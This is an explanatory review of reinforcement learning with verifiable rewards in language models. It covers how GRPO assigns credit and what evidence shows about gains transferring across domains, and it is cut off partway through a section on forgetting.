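# What Carries Over from Reinforcement Learning in Language Models: Domain Skills and General Habits of Reasoning

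## How language models are trained by reinforcement learning, and what counts as transfer

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the network to predict a huge body of text, most of it from the web. They then train it to solve problems, and since early 2025 a main way to do this has been reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training then adjusts the network to make successful attempts more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known correct one or running a program's tests, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

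Only some tasks allow such a check, including competition mathematics, code, logic puzzles and simulated workplaces. Much of what people want from a model, such as a sound legal opinion, can't be checked this way or is very expensive to check. Developers therefore train models on tasks they can score and hope for gains on other tasks. Transfer is any change, for better or worse, in performance or behaviour on tasks outside the training domain, caused by training inside it. A domain here means a family of tasks that share subject matter, format and required operations, such as competition mathematics or web shopping.

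The amount of reinforcement learning used to train language models has grown fast. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares its processor-hours with those of pretraining, the initial training on text prediction. For DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, reinforcement learning used about 5% as many hours as pretraining. For Beam, from October 2026, it used more than 1.7 times as many, but much of that time went to generating text, so reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic was smaller. Lambert puts the number of environments in current training at about a million, where an environment is a simulated setting in which a model acts over several turns, observes results and receives a score.

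After pretraining and before reinforcement learning, the model learns from written-out reasoning, and Lambert finds it unclear whether any model with little step-by-step reasoning in it still exists. This makes transfer harder to measure. In this literature, the "base model" is the model before the training stage under study, and it may already have been trained on worked solutions in every subject. An "untouched" domain is one that the reinforcement learning did not cover, even if earlier training did.

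### One training step

Take a single prompt: what remainder does 3^100 leave on division by 7? The reference answer is 4. The model samples a group of attempts, say eight, and because sampling involves chance the attempts differ. Each consists of a reasoning trace, the text the model writes while working towards an answer, and then the answer itself. One of them, invented here, might run:

> 3^100 is too large to work out in full, but the remainders of powers of 3 divided by 7 repeat, so I'll look for the cycle. 3 leaves 3, 3^2 leaves 2, 3^3 leaves 6, 3^4 leaves 4, 3^5 leaves 5, and 3^6 leaves 1, so the cycle has length 6. 100 divided by 6 leaves 2, so the answer is the second entry, which is 2. Wait, let me check that. 6 × 16 = 96, and 100 − 96 = 4, so it is the fourth entry. I am fairly confident the answer is 4.

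A program compares only the final answer, not the trace, with the reference. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form of the reward, which is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two of the eight attempts end in 4. The training method now has to turn eight rewards into eight pushes on the network. The most common way is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its central quantity is the advantage, a measure of how much better an attempt did than its siblings on the same prompt:

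advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With two correct attempts out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. A correct attempt therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. This is the version in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size when it computes the standard deviation. Software that divides by one less gives +1.62 and −0.54, a difference of no consequence here. The numbers do change a lot with the difficulty of the problem:

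| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. At the two ends of the table, where all eight attempts fail or all succeed, the advantages are zero. If all eight fail, there is no success to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from the problem's reward. The model must already solve a problem occasionally before this kind of training can make it solve the problem often.

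The update then raises the probability of each token in the attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits the size of the change by removing the incentive to go further once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1. With a band of 0.2 either way, if a token had a probability of 0.50, this batch stops pushing the probability up once it reaches 0.60. The original method also penalises drift from a fixed reference copy of the model, but many implementations now drop that penalty, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). The updated model then makes fresh attempts at other prompts, and training continues on those. Researchers call this on-policy learning because the model always learns from outputs it has just produced.

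### What shares the credit

Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. In the trace above, the final "4" receives +1.73, and so do the decision to look for a cycle, each remainder in the list, the words "Wait, check that" and the mistaken "leaves 2". An attempt with a careful check but an error in its last line would receive −0.58 for every token, including those in the check.

This is very crude over one group, but over many thousands of groups the accidents should partly cancel, leaving whatever tends to occur more often in successful attempts than in failed ones on the same problem. If checking a division raises the odds of a correct answer, checking becomes more common, even though nobody labelled it as good. Bad habits that happen to accompany success also become more common. A reward for answers alone can therefore change how a model reasons, and those changes might show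 up on tasks that have nothing to do with remainders.

Developers can assign credit to the steps and tokens of an attempt in different ways. *DeepSeekMath* got better results by scoring each step with a second, trained model than by scoring only the outcome. The original formula averages over the tokens of each attempt, so a token in a long attempt counts for less than one in a short attempt. *PrAg-PO* (2026) notes that most training libraries now weight all tokens in the group equally, and presents this as fairer to long reasoning.

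Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the same network on text from a different source. The developer supplies example answers, often from a stronger model, and training raises the probability of every token in them. SFT doesn't use the model's own answers or compare answers within a group. *DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO with one formula, which has settings for the source of the text and the weight given to each piece of it. SFT uses a fixed collection of text and always gives it a weight of 1, while GRPO uses text from the current model and can give it a negative weight.

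The paper also tested intermediate methods on a small model with 1.3 billion parameters. One method trained the model on correct answers from a frozen early copy of itself, and another, on-policy method used correct answers from the current model. The two did about equally well at first, while the copy and the current model were still nearly the same, but the on-policy method later did clearly better. GRPO did better than both. The authors credit its graded weights, including the negative ones for poor answers. However, their version of GRPO also took its rewards from a trained scoring model, while the other two methods used a plain correctness rule, so the comparison with GRPO cannot isolate the effect of learning from failures.

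### Accuracy and reach

Evaluations of these models mostly report accuracy on a single attempt, called pass@1. Many also report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97%.

Pass@1 and pass@32 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a test, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@32 is 97%. If training leaves it solving half the problems every time and the other half never, its pass@1 rises to 50% and its pass@32 falls to 50%. The trained model is much better for a user who wants one dependable answer, but it solves fewer of the problems when given 32 tries at each.

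*DeepSeekMath* found a mild form of this in 2024. Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several attempts but not pass@k, and researchers have disputed ever since whether such training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. A high pass@k doesn't show that a model can solve a problem if it could easily guess the right answer within k attempts. The remainder problem, for example, has only seven possible answers, so blind guessing would score above 99% on pass@32.

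### Three kinds of learning

The invented trace contains three different things that training might strengthen.

An execution skill is the ability to carry out a particular operation reliably. Here the skill is computing remainders, such as finding that 3^4, which is 81, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. For an agent, which acts through software, it might be calling a given tool correctly.

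A reasoning strategy is a general way of approaching a problem. In the trace, the model looks for a cycle to avoid a huge calculation. Other strategies include splitting a problem into cases, working backwards from the answer, and trying every candidate. A model can compute remainders perfectly but never look for a cycle, or look for one but get the remainders wrong.

A metacognitive behaviour monitors or steers the reasoning itself. Examples include writing "Wait, check that", abandoning a wrong result, and stating a degree of confidence at the end.

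Real traces contain recognisable counterparts of execution, strategy and metacognition. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applies a scheme that the mathematician and education researcher Alan Schoenfeld developed from recordings of people solving problems aloud. GPT-5 labelled 410,991 sentences from 15 models working on 100 problems, and it agreed with human labels on 86% of the sentences in a hand-labelled sample. The "implement" label is close to execution, "plan" and "explore" are close to strategy, and "verify" and "monitor" are close to metacognition. When Qwen-3-32B answered without extended reasoning, 66% of its text was implementing, 1% exploring and 3% verifying. With extended reasoning, the shares were 37%, 12% and 11%. The answers were also about five times as long, so the amount of verifying text grew roughly fifteenfold.

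These shares do not show where the habits came from. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1 had much the same profile as R1, spending 11% of its text on verification compared with R1's 10%. A model can therefore pick up the look of careful reasoning from examples. The shares also do not measure whether the checks catch errors.

Researchers also draw the boundaries in different places. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, sort reasoning into 28 elements. They classify verification and backtracking as operations, along with abstraction, but treat choosing a strategy as metacognitive. This report instead classifies an act by what it is about, so it separates calculating a remainder, which is about numbers, from checking, which is about the reasoner's own work. Their main result is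 relevant under either classification. Across 192,000 model traces and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud, the models showed nearly every element that people did but differed in monitoring and control. When people went wrong, their reasoning became less coherent and they commented more on their own state, whereas incorrect model traces stayed highly coherent.

The terms monitoring and control come from the psychology of memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta level, which holds a model of that work. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta level. In control, the meta level starts, continues or ends an action at the object level. In the trace, finding that 100 − 96 = 4 is monitoring, and replacing the second entry with the fourth is control.

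Control provides no information by itself, so monitoring can fail while control works, or the reverse. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it. They later recalled 49%. The students were able to stop studying when they chose, but they stopped too early because they overestimated what they would recall. Similarly, a language model might backtrack readily but at the wrong moments, or detect an error and continue anyway. It may also monitor too late. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, point out that common set-ups generate an answer and then verify it, without assessing the task before reasoning begins. They propose adding this assessment but do not test it experimentally.

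Nelson and Narens also treat people's reports about their own minds as data that contain distortions and need explaining, not as accurate descriptions. The same approach suits a statement like "I am fairly confident" in a model's trace. The statement is part of the model's output, and its value depends on how often such statements accompany correct answers.

### Near, far, and what the tasks share

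Psychologists speak of near transfer when the new task closely resembles the practised one, and of far transfer when the two seem remote. For a model trained on competition algebra, harder algebra is near and web shopping is far. These terms are imprecise. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame a century of inconclusive argument about far transfer on studies whose test tasks differed from the training tasks in different ways. They set out nine dimensions along which transfer can vary, including the knowledge domain, the time elapsed and the purpose of the task, and they think a single figure for the size of far transfer is misguided. Research on models uses the broad term "out-of-distribution" for tasks unlike the training tasks. The term is informative only when researchers specify the difference, such as longer problems, harder ones, another subject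 or another interface.

An old theory held that studying Latin and geometry would strengthen the mind for everything, as if it were a muscle. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth rejected this in 1901 and argued that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two contain identical elements. The National Academies' *Transfer* explains that it is hard to say what an element is. Anyone who infers the shared elements from the transfer they observed is arguing in a circle.

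In the 1980s, Mark Singley and John Anderson wrote down 107 rules that were enough to simulate editing in three text-editing programs, then taught people the programs one after another. Some rules applied to every editor and some to only one. The number of shared rules predicted how much faster people learned the next editor. Anderson, Reder and Simon stress in *Applications and Misapplications of Cognitive Psychology to Mathematics Education* that transfer was large even between editors that looked very different, provided that they had a common abstract structure. On this account, transfer depends on shared operations and has little to do with how similar the tasks look.

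The rules predicted 33% transfer between the line-by-line editors and the full-screen editor, but people showed 62%. Taatgen concludes in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* that the true elements are smaller than whole rules. He breaks each rule into steps that move or compare single pieces of information, whatever their content. Tasks with no subject matter in common can share these steps, which could explain how far transfer happens.

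Skill at one task may not transfer to another, even when the two look alike. In an experiment that the National Academies describe, people solved problems such as "does A + 2 = C?" for 12 sessions of nearly 500 trials each. At first, each extra step through the alphabet added 486 milliseconds to their response time, and by the end it added 45. When they got the same task with ten new letters, the time per step rose almost to its original level, because they had switched from counting to remembering answers for particular letters. A model that has seen a problem type many times could improve in the same way, by storing answers while appearing to learn an operation.

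Learners can also fail to use the structure that two problems share. Anderson and colleagues recount a study in which people read about a general who splits up his army to converge on a fortress, and then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. Both problems can be solved by sending weak forces from several directions. About 10% of people solve the tumour problem unaided, compared with about 30% of those who had read the story. The figure rose greatly when people were told that the story might help, because most had what they needed but had not connected it with the new problem.

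The shared-operations account makes rough predictions for language models. Remainder arithmetic should help only where remainders come up, as in calendar problems or some kinds of code. Looking for a cycle should help with anything that repeats, if the model recognises the repetition. Checking seems able to transfer most widely, because its trigger need not be specific to any subject. Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, makes that argument for people: a mental rule that responds to an abstract cue such as "attention has drifted" can apply in any task where attention drifts. The argument is theoretical and leaves open how general the gains from such training are. A model could also carry the habit of checking into a new domain without being able to check well there, since checking a division takes arithmetic and checking a purchase on a website takes an understanding of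 the page.

The analogy with people is limited because Singley and Anderson could list their rules beforehand, whereas nobody can yet list the operations inside a large network. Explanations of transfer in these models therefore risk the same circularity that troubled Thorndike's theory. Experimenters can avoid it by building artificial tasks whose operations they choose themselves, but such tasks are further from real use. With either kind of evidence, the question is which of the three (execution skills, reasoning strategies or metacognitive behaviours) reinforcement learning carries into tasks the model was not trained on, how far, and under what conditions.

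## How far gains in one domain reach into others

The simplest test of transfer is to train a model in one domain and measure it in others. Several groups did this in 2025, and their conclusions conflict. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) found that a model trained only on mathematics also improved at programming, science questions and even conversation. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) found that another model trained this way got slightly worse, on average, outside mathematics. The two groups started from very different models, which explains a good part of the conflict. Some of the rest comes from the software that reads the models' answers.

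### Training on mathematics alone

Huan and colleagues first tested more than 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) that various developers had trained to reason. Most that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other domains. Across sizes and model families, models trained by reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains than models trained by SFT. But the models also differed in their data and training recipes, so this comparison could not isolate the effect of the training method.

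For a cleaner comparison, they trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one with GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) method, rewarding only correct answers. They trained the other by SFT on correct solutions that the larger Qwen3-32B had written with its extended reasoning switched off. The scores below are percentages, and the last column gives the RL model's gain as a fraction of the base model's score.

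| Test | Base | SFT | RL | Relative gain, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 3.285 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 3.086 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 0.454 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 0.211 |
| **Other reasoning** | | | | |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 0.354 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 0.367 |
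| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 5.112 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | 0.069 |
| **Non-reasoning** | | | | |
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 1.820 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | 0.093 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 0.012 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 0.140 |

To turn such scores into one number, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index:

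relative gain of a group = average over its tests of (trained score − base score) / base score

Transferability Index = 100 × relative gain of the group / relative gain in mathematics

The RL model's average relative gain is (3.285 + 3.086 + 0.454 + 0.211) / 4 = 1.759 in mathematics and (1.820 + 0.093 + 0.012 + 0.140) / 4 = 0.516 on the non-reasoning tests. The index is 100 × 0.516 / 1.759, or 29.3, which counts as positive transfer because it is above zero.

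Almost all of that 29.3 comes from CoQA, where the base model scored only 10.0%. The RL model's 28.2% on that test counts as a gain of 182%, while going from 67.7% to 74.0% on MC-TACO counts as 9%. Without CoQA, the index drops to about 5. The RL model still improved on all three remaining tests, but only by 0.8 to 6.3 points.

The "other reasoning" group has the same problem with ACPBench. The formula gives 83.9 for the RL model and 85.7 for the SFT model, which would make SFT slightly better. Without ACPBench, the figures are 15 and about −0.5. The 2025 paper reports 79.6 for the RL model and an average score of 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0. A second SFT model, trained on solutions written without extended reasoning, reached an index of 741.5 because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was tiny for this model.

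Training on mathematics with RL raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.9 points, while SFT on mathematics lowered it by 7.8 points and lowered the IFEval score by 26.9. The SFT model reasoned at length even when asked to write a resignation email.

It is less clear that reinforcement learning itself produces these gains. The ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* reports that the key factor is on-policy training, whether the training signal comes from rewards or from supervised learning. On-policy training also changed the model's internal representations and word choices less than off-policy training did. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, from the same conference, finds that performance outside the training domain first fell under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then recovered and improved with longer training, so a short run can make SFT look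 worse than it is.

### Where the gains shrink or vanish

Hu and colleagues used 16 benchmarks to test 18 open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning. The benchmarks covered mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. After reinforcement learning, the models scored an average of 2.87 percentage points higher in the domains they were trained on and 3.19 points lower in other domains.

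The models vary widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own domain. Outside it, three fell by more than 23 points and one rose by 24, while the other 14 lost an average of 0.3. So most of the average loss comes from a few models. DeepScaleR and STILL-3 were both trained on mathematics from the same predecessor, but outside mathematics DeepScaleR gained 1.7 points and STILL-3 lost 1.3.

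Hu and colleagues then ran their own training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained one copy each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code and knowledge-intensive reasoning. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 outside it. In a run measured every 100 steps, the gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 to 4.7 points by step 1,200 as training continued, while the loss elsewhere grew from 0.3 to 1.5.

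The mathematics copy's results elsewhere differed between programming and knowledge tests. It improved on six of the seven programming tests, for example from 17.5% to 20.3% on LiveCodeBench. On the knowledge tests, it fell from 52.0% to 44.7% in finance and from 26.1% to 23.3% on medical exam questions, barely changed in legal reasoning, and rose slightly on the other two. The overall average counts every question equally, so a fall on one large test can outweigh gains on several small ones.

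They propose that gains carry over between domains with similar reasoning patterns. To measure similarity separately from transfer, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work through 1,470 tasks and GPT-4o label each step as planning, executing, verifying and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains using the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum over step types of (p − q) × ln(p / q), where p and q are the shares of that type in the two domains. Identical mixes give 0. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge tasks.

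This avoids the circularity in Thorndike's theory, because the similarity isn't inferred from the transfer. But it doesn't explain the results very well. The divergence is the same in both directions, yet the copy trained on knowledge tasks improved in mathematics, while the copy trained on mathematics did not improve on knowledge tasks overall. The knowledge copy even got worse on the knowledge tests, although its reward on its own training questions rose by 71%. Comparing the mix of step types also ignores the facts each problem requires. A medical problem and an algebra problem can both need a plan followed by a calculation, but the medical problem also needs medical knowledge, which practice in algebra won't provide.

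The pattern also changed with the starting model. When Hu and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points outside it. Its score on the medical exam questions rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its score on MBPP, a test of basic programming, fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. This is nearly the reverse of the expected pattern, and it seems unlikely that mathematics problems taught the model that much medicine.

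### Which domains benefit from training elsewhere

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied a wider set of domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Their training set, Guru, has 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output or input without running it) and tables. They trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on each domain separately, using 3,000 problems per domain.

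Mathematics, code and science improved after training in other domains, but logic, simulation and tables improved much less and needed training in their own domain for substantial gains. The pattern was very similar for both model sizes. Training on all 18,000 problems together worked about as well as training on the target domain alone, and sometimes better, so the domains hardly interfered with one another.

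Cheng and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from pretraining, which included a great deal of mathematics, code and science but fewer logic puzzles. Training in almost any domain could therefore bring out what the models had already learned about those subjects, but they had more left to learn about puzzles. MBZUAI's *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), an account of the study from the Abu Dhabi university where several of the researchers work, goes further and describes reasoning as a collection of domain-specific skills.

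The hypothesis is plausible, but the study did not measure how much of each domain appeared in the models' pretraining data. Difficulty could also explain some of the results. Within mathematics, scores on the easier MATH500 and AMC tests rose readily with training in other domains, while scores on the harder AIME rose considerably less. The tasks with the lowest starting scores, including ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, showed almost no gain. Because a domain can be both rare in pretraining and hard, these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

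The repeated-sampling results fit the pretraining account better. On AIME, the 7B base model caught up with the fully trained Guru model at 64 attempts per problem, which suggests that training mostly made existing solutions more reliable. On zebra puzzles, where the solver must deduce who lives in which house from a list of clues, the trained models solved problems that the base models did not solve with repeated sampling. But Guru's training data includes zebra puzzles, so this result shows learning within a domain.

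Cheng and colleagues also compared the Guru models with models from other developers who had concentrated on mathematics. Open-Reasoner-Zero, at 32 billion parameters, scored 47.5% on AIME, against 34.9% for the Guru model of the same size, and was also better at graduate-level science. But on zebra puzzles it scored 0.5%, against 45.2% for the Guru model. The puzzle score gives partial credit, so 0.5% is suspiciously low and may partly reflect answers in a format the software could not read. Still, the result is no evidence that skill at competition mathematics carried over to these puzzles.

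The difficulty of the training problems matters as well. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics twice, once with the full range of problems and once with mostly hard ones:

| Test | Full range | Mostly hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
| AMC | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval (easier programming) | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
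| LiveCodeBench (harder programming) | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab (easier tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (harder tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

Training on hard problems improved accuracy in mathematics but lowered it on easier tasks in other domains. Accuracy on HumanEval and HiTab collapsed partway through training. However, these tests used at most 200 questions each, so a difference of three points can easily arise by chance. The fall on HumanEval is the main evidence for harm, and it comes from one pair of training runs.

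Much more generous transfer appears in Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time and tested it on others. A dash marks a combination that they did not report:

| Tested on | Before training | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
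|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| ARC (visual puzzles as text) | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |

Thirteen of the 16 combinations improved. Training on algorithms raised algebra scores by 29 points and geometry scores by 22. Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that the model acquired general reasoning skills. But the model scored only 0.8% on geometry before this training, and a model can score that badly for reasons that have little to do with geometry.

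### Learning where to put the answer

To score a model, software must first find the answer in the model's text. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of the apparent transfer comes from this step. In one school science question, the correct option is B. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics wrote the B inside a box, a piece of mathematical markup common in solutions. Software that looks only in boxes marks the first answer wrong and the second right.

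Across 500 such questions, the measured gain in accuracy from training was 30.6 points when the scoring software accepted only boxed answers. Lyu then scored the same texts with a program that accepts any clearly stated answer, boxed or not, and the gain shrank to 9.8 points. The 20.8-point difference, 68% of the original gain, reflects only where the model wrote its answers.

Lyu repeated this for four pairs of 7B models, before and after training, on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. Scoring software from public repositories reported an average gain of 22.5 points, but only 4.0 points remained when Lyu's program read the answers regardless of format. Across all four pairs, format accounted for 82% of the gain, or 77% when independent language models read the answers instead of Lyu's program. Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt reduced the 82% only to 79%, because the base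 models often still left out the box.

This is not an estimate of how much published results exaggerate, because Lyu generated the texts with new prompts and used the scoring programs on some tests that their developers do not use them for. The measured gain also depends heavily on the scoring program. On the 500 science questions, the gain was just 1.0 point with a program that also searches for letters in plain text, and there was a loss of 1.8 points with one that searches for a line beginning "Answer:". Format accounted for about 2% of the gain for a pair of 32B models with a different training recipe, whose base model already used boxes when asked.

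The same problem shows up in the scores of Hu and colleagues. One of their tests asks whether a statement about a table is true or false, so guessing should score about 50%. The Skywork model fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on it, and a 14B coding model rose from 4.3% to 64.7%. Poor reasoning would not produce scores so far below 50%, so the scoring software presumably could not find most of the answers. Skywork is one of the three models with very large losses outside their training domains, and the 14B model is the one with the very large gain. Another of the three, a 7B coding model, solved 0.5% of MBPP's basic programming problems before training and 76.8% after. Format can therefore inflate both losses and gains, including gains inside the training domain.

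Answer format may also have affected the results of Huan and colleagues. ACPBench scores rose from 10.7% to between 65% and 69% under reinforcement learning and under both kinds of SFT. Since three such different treatments produced similar gains, the most likely explanation is that the base model was failing to give usable answers. HaluEval mostly asks yes-or-no questions, so the SFT model's score of 2.3% probably reflects unreadable answers too. Some of the harm attributed to SFT may therefore be a formatting problem, which would still annoy users but doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the ability.

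Stojanovski and colleagues gave the model a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and a further 0.2 for correct formatting, and they attribute the early jump in reward partly to the formatting reward. Their tables count only correct answers, but a badly presented answer can still be marked wrong, and they did not run a comparison that rewarded format alone. Formatting may explain part of the gains on outside benchmarks. After training on the library's mathematics, the Qwen model gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 9.7 on MATH. The GSM8K prompt included eight worked examples, which show the model how to answer, while the MATH prompt included none. The larger gain on MATH could come from its harder problems or from the lack of examples.

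Cheng and colleagues took more care, training each model until its accuracy levelled off, keeping the same general instructions for every run and repeating the experiment on the 32B model, which follows instructions better. These precautions make format a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, but the researchers did not measure how much it contributed.

### Why the studies disagree and what holds up

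How far gains spread depends heavily on what the model could already do. A base model like Qwen3-14B-Base continues text and often doesn't answer questions in a usable way, so almost any training that rewards finished answers will raise its scores across many domains. The 1.5B model of Hu and colleagues had already learned long reasoning by imitation, so it had little left to gain from learning to answer, and small losses were easier to see. Both measurements count as transfer under the definition used here, but only the one for Qwen3-14B-Base includes this general improvement in answering.

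Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove that advantage by giving every model, including the base, some practice on the test before measuring it. They used reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's other questions, where they rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own answers. In the original papers, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led their base model in mathematics by 27 points on average. After the practice, that lead almost disappeared, although a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. The result shows that a base model can catch up with very little outside information, but not that the original gains were only format, because the practice is itself reinforcement learning.

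Mathematics is a poor test of transfer for Qwen models because their scores rise so easily. Lyu recounts an experiment in which rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B merely for putting its answer in a box raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. If training on knowledge questions, algorithms or games also raises mathematics scores, that alone is weak evidence that the model learned a reasoning skill from them.

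The studies also differ in what they count as another domain. Algebra and algorithms in Reasoning Gym are both short, generated puzzles with exact answers, and they probably share many operations. Competition mathematics and legal documents share far fewer. A model trained in one domain could plausibly gain 29 points in a similar domain and nothing in a very different one. Barnett and Ceci's objection to a single figure for far transfer also applies to these averages.

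The evidence is strongest for gains carrying over from mathematics to programming. They appeared in the raw 14B model, in the already trained 1.5B model and in both model sizes in the Guru experiment. Llama was an exception, as its score on MBPP fell. Programming tests run the code, so a model cannot raise its score just by learning to put its answer letter in a box, though it must still present its code where the software expects it. The scores don't show what carried over. A model may handle the calculations inside a program more reliably, plan better or check its work more.

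The advantage of reinforcement learning over ordinary SFT also looks real, at least for training on a stronger model's solutions and at the lengths Huan and colleagues tested. After training on mathematics alone, their RL model improved at programming while their SFT model got worse. The contrast is less secure on HaluEval and CoQA, where the SFT model's scores are so low that formatting problems could well explain them.

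For medicine, law and finance, the evidence supports neither broad gains nor broad damage. Huan and colleagues' RL model gained 2.6 points on medical questions, while the copy that Hu and colleagues trained on mathematics lost 2.8 points on a different medical test. Apart from the fall in finance, most of that copy's other changes on knowledge tasks were small. Large changes in either direction mostly come from models that started or ended with implausibly low scores.

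Weak transfer to unfamiliar puzzles is better supported, because the Guru experiment found it at two model sizes and with some protection against format effects. The main evidence against it comes from Reasoning Gym, where training on logic or games raised scores on cognition tasks by 13 points. But Reasoning Gym used a smaller model and more similar tasks, and it didn't control for format. None of these controlled experiments used a model larger than 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues report that size didn't improve transfer, but some of their comparisons also changed the underlying model, and their paper gives two different figures, 23.3 and 38.8 points, for one model's loss outside its domain.

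## Why learning from its own attempts protects a model's other abilities

Training a model in one domain can give it new abilities in another, but it can also damage abilities it already had there. A transfer score combines both effects. Huan and colleagues found that their RL model improved at programming, while their SFT model lost much of its ability to follow instructions.

Researchers call the damage forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measure it separately from what the model learns:

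gain = accuracy on the trained task after training − accuracy on it before

drop = average over the other tasks of (accuracy before − accuracy after)

The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on following instructions, general knowledge or a number game. They then tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, and on mathematics and two safety tests. SFT sometimes improved performance on the trained task more than RL did, but it consistently lowered scores on the other tests more. Much of the case that RL "generalises better" rests on its smaller drop in those scores.

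### Two routes to the same accuracy

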